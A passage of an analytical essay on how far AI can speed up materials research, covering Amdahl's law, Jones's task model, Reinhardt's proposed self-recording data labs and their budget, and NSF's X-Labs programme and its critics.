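A simple formula shows how much the untouched stages matter. Let p be the share of the total time that AI can speed up, and s the factor by which it speeds up that share. If the whole process used to take one unit of time, the part that AI helps with now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up is therefore:

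1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose discovery takes up a tenth of the total time and AI makes it ten times faster. Then p is 0.1, s is 10, and the whole process becomes only about 1.1 times faster. If AI also makes pilot trials and some of the testing ten times faster, p rises to 0.6 and the whole process becomes about 2.2 times faster. The table applies the formula to a process that used to take 50 years. The shares are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for materials in general.

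| Share of time AI speeds up (p) | Gain if that share goes 10 times faster | Gain if that share takes no time at all | 50 years becomes, at 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 45.5 years |
| 0.6 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 23 years |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 10 times | 9.5 years |

For a tenfold speedup, roughly what Amodei predicts for biology, AI must be able to speed up at least 90% of the work (p ≥ 0.9). If p is exactly 0.9, AI would have to cut the time for that work to zero. For materials, AI would have to speed up most of the testing, construction and search for customers, as well as the research.

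Something like this already seems to be happening across science. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, but nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing.

The formula does not cover parallel trials, because it assumes that people carry out the same steps, one after another, on one material. If scaling up a material takes five years and works one time in ten, a company that tried one material at a time would need 50 years, on average, to get a success. Trying 20 at once would not make any single trial faster, but it would give the company an 88% chance of at least one success within five years, provided that the materials did not share the same flaws. The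 company would have to pay for 20 pilot programmes, so this works best where trials are cheap. AI could help by supplying better candidates and stopping hopeless trials early.

Choosing a material that is easy to make is another way around the formula, because it removes slow steps. Spurgeon and colleagues imagine two semiconductors. One performs ten times better than existing materials by the usual laboratory measure, but needs another five years of work to reach the market and may never get there. The other is only three times better, but existing processes can make it, and packaged prototypes are ready within 18 months. The comparison slightly favours the second material, because a prototype is not yet a product on the market. Still, an engineer would often be right to choose the second, while an AI system told to maximise laboratory performance would choose the first.

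Jones applies similar reasoning to research as a whole, and his limits are less strict. In his model, a research project consists of many tasks, and a number called θ (theta) determines how badly the slow tasks hold back the rest. When θ is −1, the tasks combine as in the formula above, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated θ at about −1 for the median scientific field, but it compared the people on research teams, not their machines.

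The main difference is that Jones lets a laboratory spend the money it saves on the tasks that people still do. If machines account for a third of research spending (p is one third) and become infinitely productive, the simple formula limits the gain to 1.5 times, while Jones gets 2.25 times. The gain under Jones's assumptions falls to 1.44 times if AI can perform only half of the machines' tasks and the rest still need microscopes, furnaces and buildings.

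Bigger gains require AI to take over work from people. If machines were infinitely productive and took over a quarter of the tasks that researchers now do, progress could become up to four times faster. If they took over 90%, it could become up to 225 times faster. A tenfold gain becomes possible when AI takes over about half of the tasks. If it takes over 80%, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach that gain.

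Jones's figure of half can't be compared directly with the 90% in the simple formula, because Jones counts tasks and measures progress per dollar, while the formula counts time. Money that AI saves can pay for more technicians or a second pilot plant, but it can't make a five-year ageing test finish in one year. Jones's model is therefore the better guide when shortages of money or staff delay a material, and the simple formula is better when the delay comes from running a test or building a factory.

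## Research institutions, funding and the labs Reinhardt proposes

Jones's model assumes that a laboratory can move the money it saves to whatever still holds its research back. Reinhardt says researchers at American universities often can't do this. A grant usually pays for one project that the researcher described in advance, and it specifies how much they may spend on chemicals, people and equipment. Reinhardt hasn't separately argued that such rules would keep delaying science if AI improved, but this follows from his account, because researchers who used AI to plan better experiments would still need permission to buy the apparatus.

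### Why grants favour students over robots

On Complex Systems, Reinhardt said that most US funding for pre-commercial research goes to universities, where a principal investigator, usually a professor, applies for it and is responsible for the results. He compared this to a start-up whose only executive has to do all the fundraising and can raise money only for four very specific projects.

Funders usually reserve staff money for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and they allow very little for equipment. Reinhardt has heard professors explain why five students are moving drops of liquid between containers when a robot could do it. The professors say money for students is easy to get, so they see no reason to buy robots.

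If this is common, it slows AI directly, because both the A-Lab and GPT-5's protein experiment depended on robots. A university laboratory with the best AI model might still have students pipetting by hand. But Reinhardt offered only anecdotes and did not estimate how many laboratories would automate if the rules changed.

Students also take their tacit knowledge with them when they graduate. Reinhardt likened the system to a software company that gives every new feature to its interns.

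He added that bureaucracy takes up about 40% of professors' working hours. McKenzie traced the figure to a survey of more than 6,000 researchers with federal grants, first published in 2007, and noted that later surveys found similar levels. AI could write much of this paperwork, but it would do this for every applicant. If the number of grants stayed the same, reviewers would have more proposals to read and researchers would be no more likely to win one.

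### Licensing offices, investors and companies

A university normally owns what its researchers invent at work, so an inventor who wants to start a company has to ask the university's technology transfer office for a licence. Reinhardt says these offices feel no urgency and often demand monthly payments from the first day or an unreasonable share of the company. He told McKenzie that "the world would be better if we burned them to the ground", although he generally prefers to reform institutions.

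His evidence is that only 16% of the offices make a profit, and that the University of Waterloo in Canada lets inventors keep their inventions and has done well. The profit figure shows that the offices are a poor way to raise money for research, but an office that loses money could still be good at getting inventions into use. Waterloo is only one university, and it might have produced successful companies under other rules. Neither point shows how many companies the offices have prevented, which Reinhardt raised as an open question.

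Faster research would make slow licence negotiations matter more. If the research takes five years and the negotiation takes one, the negotiation is a sixth of the total time. If AI cut the research to six months, the negotiation would be two thirds of the total.

Reinhardt sees little room for this kind of work outside the universities. He found with his own company that investors are too impatient, and he writes that large companies have "gutted" their research departments and left much of their innovation to start-ups. Businesses did supply $709 billion of the $940 billion that the United States spent on research and development in 2023, according to McKenzie's notes, but these figures are a poor measure of early research. About two thirds of the $940 billion went on development, the last step before a product, and companies can count new software features as development and claim a tax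 credit for them.

### AI under the present incentives

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, Nature, 2026) analysed 41 million papers and gives some idea of what happens when researchers get AI but their incentives stay the same. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but as a group they covered a range of topics that was almost 5% narrower.

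This fits Reinhardt's view of universities. People whose careers depend on papers will tend to use AI where data are plentiful and results come quickly. But the study can't show that the incentives are responsible. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI in the first place. The topics may also have narrowed because AI only worked where a good dataset already existed, and that narrowing would happen under any funding system. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar scientists under different funding rules. Counts of papers also don't show whether the research led to useful technology.

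### Funding organisations instead of projects

Reinhardt proposed his general remedy before his proposal for AI. In *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022), published by the Institute for Progress, he asked the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university science, to spend $100 million a year for ten years on 5 to 15 independent research organisations. They would receive block grants, which each organisation could spend at its discretion.

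Philanthropists would pick the organisations first. NSF would then add to their donations, giving relatively more to an organisation with many donors than to one with a single rich backer. An independent board would grade each organisation every year, and NSF would expel any that got an F, or a D three years running. Another $100 million a year would permanently support the best two.

Reinhardt backed this with examples of private projects that had outpaced government ones. He noted that SpaceX had tested several versions of its Starship rocket in the time it took NASA's contractors to test-fire the main engines of the Space Launch System once. The example is weaker now because, despite SpaceX's faster testing, NASA's rocket sent a capsule round the Moon in November 2022, five months before SpaceX first tried to fly a complete Starship.

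### A laboratory that records itself

Reinhardt also wants block grants for his proposed AI laboratories, which he calls unstructured data generation labs. Their researchers would wear body cameras, and each lab would log every keystroke and every instruction to a machine.

Reinhardt gives two reasons for doing research, recording and AI training in the same lab. Models that learn from trivial research won't be able to do serious research. And nobody yet knows which data will be useful, so a lab that only collected recordings might collect the wrong ones.

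Each lab would have four teams: one to do the research, one to collect data and build AI tools, one to pass the results to outsiders, and one to give the others technical support. Reinhardt thinks it is critical that the teams have similar status and resources, presumably so that the scientists don't treat the data team as a nuisance.

Reinhardt would define the labs by their equipment, such as lasers or cleanrooms for making tiny devices, because a fashionable research topic might not last as long as the lab. He also doubts that universities or national laboratories could host them. Both have become too bureaucratic, he says, and refitting their equipment and procedures would be at least as hard as starting again.

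Experts would review the labs after two years and again after five, judging what each had achieved. Reinhardt prefers this to milestones because researchers can't predict their results or how long they will take. He says the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge won 12 Nobel prizes this way. That laboratory has lasted for decades, though, and Reinhardt's would close after eight years by default. He wants the time limit to stop the labs from existing only to preserve themselves, and to make their broad remit politically acceptable. The limit would also mean staff spent the last year or two looking for other jobs.

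#### The budget

The programme would cost $2 billion. In the first two years, 20 pilot organisations would get $10 million each, or $200 million in all. Five of them would continue through two three-year phases, at a combined $900 million per phase.

In the proposal's summary, each of the five labs gets $50 million a year, which comes to only $750 million per phase. A later passage puts the figure at $60 million, which does come to $900 million. At the lower rate, the whole programme would cost $1.7 billion.

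Companies could pay 25% to 50% of the cost in exchange for preferential access to the data. Reinhardt thinks this would keep the research close to practical needs. But it conflicts with his aim of making the data a public good, because the more a company pays for early access, the less it will want competitors to get the same data cheaply.

It would also be hard to tell whether the labs had worked. Reinhardt doesn't say how anyone would measure the 10- to 100-fold gain in research productivity he hopes for. One of his tests is whether the labs make breakthroughs they wouldn't have made without AI. The programme could run a few of its 20 pilots without AI tools for comparison, but he doesn't propose this.

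#### Safety

Reinhardt would leave the safety rules to a separate security organisation, because good practice changes too quickly to fix in advance. He suggests excluding the most dangerous research, including weapons-related chemistry and experiments that give viruses new abilities. Only vetted people would get the raw data and the more powerful models. Before releasing any model or dataset, the labs would have to test whether it could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He admits that "there is no airtight way" to make science easier without also helping people who want to do harm.

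His own argument suggests that the danger is serious. If people can't grow nanotubes from a published recipe because they lack the know-how, the same lack probably stops some people from making weapons from published biology. Good recordings would make both easier. Excluding dangerous fields would help only partly, because techniques like growing cells and editing genes, which are on his list for the first labs, have both harmless and harmful uses.

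### Would the recordings be worth it?

The people in these labs would spend their working days on camera. Reinhardt would remove faces and voices from the datasets, which would give some protection from outsiders, but colleagues could often still work out who had spoiled an experiment. He doesn't say whether managers could use the recordings to assess staff. If they could, people would have a reason to hide their mistakes, and the models need examples of mistakes to learn troubleshooting.

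Reinhardt has met resistance to much milder record-keeping. As a doctoral student, he suggested that his laboratory use Git, standard software that records every change to a program, but his colleagues thought it sounded like work. He treats monitoring as something to test, and the pilots would have to show that people can do productive research under it.

The value of the recordings is also uncertain. GPT-5 managed without them in the protein experiment, and five labs would produce far less material than the internet, to which Reinhardt compares the labs. If each lab had 100 people wearing cameras for 2,000 hours a year, six years would yield 6 million hours of video. YouTube has reported that its users upload 500 hours a minute, a rate that would produce as much in just over a week. An hour of expert laboratory work is worth far more for this purpose than an hour of ordinary video, and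 machine logs would add to the material, but the internet worked so well in large part because of its size.

The recordings would be most useful for work that is hard to automate and slow to repeat, such as repairing an unreliable reactor. Early on, the pilots could run a cheaper test by recording a few technicians doing this kind of work and checking whether a model trained on the videos diagnoses faults better than one trained only on the manuals.

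Private companies may do this work first. Reinhardt thought they were unlikely to do it except in very profitable areas such as health. But in Speculative Technologies' *Spectech Lessons and Updated Hypotheses from 2025*, he noted that Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences and Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus had raised huge amounts of money for AI in science. The investment firm Contrary Research reports in *Periodic Labs* that the company, which started in 2025, is connecting AI to autonomous laboratories in the hope of finding a high-temperature superconductor. Reinhardt seems to have underestimated how much investors would pay for materials research once AI was involved. His other reason for using public money is stronger, because a company has little reason to share data it has paid for. These companies may not even collect the data he wants, since they don't need to film people to run robots.

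In the same review of 2025, Reinhardt wrote that ambitious research organisations need to depend mainly on private funding, because governments run into "fundamental tensions" over such work. He called this one of his organisation's big theses. The position is awkward because he had asked Congress for $2 billion a few months earlier, though he could reply that nobody else would pay for a public good on that scale.

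### The government's X-Labs

No government appears to have funded Reinhardt's labs, but the United States has started a programme that shares some of their features. In May 2026 NSF announced X-Labs, which will spend $1.5 billion over ten years on independent research teams. The name and much of the idea come from an Institute for Progress proposal for 25 such labs. That proposal lists *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* as further reading. Adam Russell, who runs the NSF programme, similarly described a chance to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects" in an interview, *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026).

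The table compares Reinhardt's labs with the original X-Labs proposal and the programme that NSF launched.

| | Reinhardt's data labs | X-Labs as first proposed | X-Labs as launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 20 pilots at $10 million each over two years | Planning grants of $1–3 million over two years | Up to $1.5 million over about nine months |
| Full funding for each lab | $50 or $60 million a year for up to six years | $10–50 million a year for seven years | Up to $50 million a year |
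| What continued funding depends on | Expert reviews of past results | Competition, with at most 70% of labs renewing | Milestones |
| Requirement to record all work | Yes | No | No general requirement |

The use of milestones is an important difference. A team that has promised a certain result by a certain date is less free to pursue a surprising one, which is why Reinhardt wanted experts to judge the work afterwards. NSF also wants its labs to go beyond papers and datasets and produce technology ready for private investment, whereas the dataset is one of the main products of Reinhardt's labs.

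The programme is also small, averaging $150 million a year. That is enough for three labs at the maximum rate, or more if NSF gives some teams less.

In September 2026 NSF added AI for physical systems to its list of topics. A team could propose a lab like Reinhardt's under that topic. The other topics are scientific instruments, quantum systems, the link between genetic sequences and their function, and the physical limits of computing.

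X-Labs are supposed to be independent of universities, but universities can help create them. *The Institute for Progress and Science*, a blog post about the programme, reports that a university may lead a first-stage application if it plans to turn the lab into a separate organisation. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* gives a deadline of 9 November 2026 for the university's researchers to compete for a place. University involvement may bring in good teams, but some could start out under the university rules that the programme was meant to avoid.

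#### What the critics say

Neal Lane, a former NSF director, is among the critics of the X-Labs programme, according to Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'* (2026). Timing was part of the trouble, because NSF announced X-Labs while its core budget faced a proposed cut of 55% (Buntz, 2026, *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'*). University researchers feared that the new labs would take money from them.

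Daniel Correa of the Federation of American Scientists disputes this in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (Correa, 2026). He writes that X-Labs use only about 2% of NSF's budget, and that the money comes from a part of the agency Congress created to try new methods. That is a fair answer at the present budget. But if Congress cut the total by 55% and kept X-Labs' funding the same, their share would rise to more than 4%, and protecting them would look more like choosing them over ordinary grants.

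Correa also reports that Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, doubts that government money is the right way to expand independent labs. Reinhardt's remarks about private funding suggest a similar doubt. Correa replies that philanthropists have already tested the idea with focused research organisations, temporary nonprofits that work on one problem. One result was a 27-fold reduction in the cost of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Correa helped to promote these organisations and chose the examples himself, so the examples show that the model can work but not how often it does.

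Others worry about accountability. In its January 2026 *Response Letter*, CASC, a coalition of academic computing centres, asked NSF for independent audits and clear rules for choosing, continuing and ending the labs. At webinars after the launch, officials answered most questions about eligibility, ownership of inventions and milestones by saying they would work out the terms with each team, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. NSF had not yet written the criteria for full funding. Reinhardt's proposal has a similar gap, since he wants reviewers to agree in advance on what good results look like but doesn't define them.

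In early December 2026, NSF listed no winning teams on the programme's website and was still advertising a January webinar for applicants. Russell told Ruiz that every team's first stage lasts about nine months, so a team NSF chose in January would finish it around October 2027.
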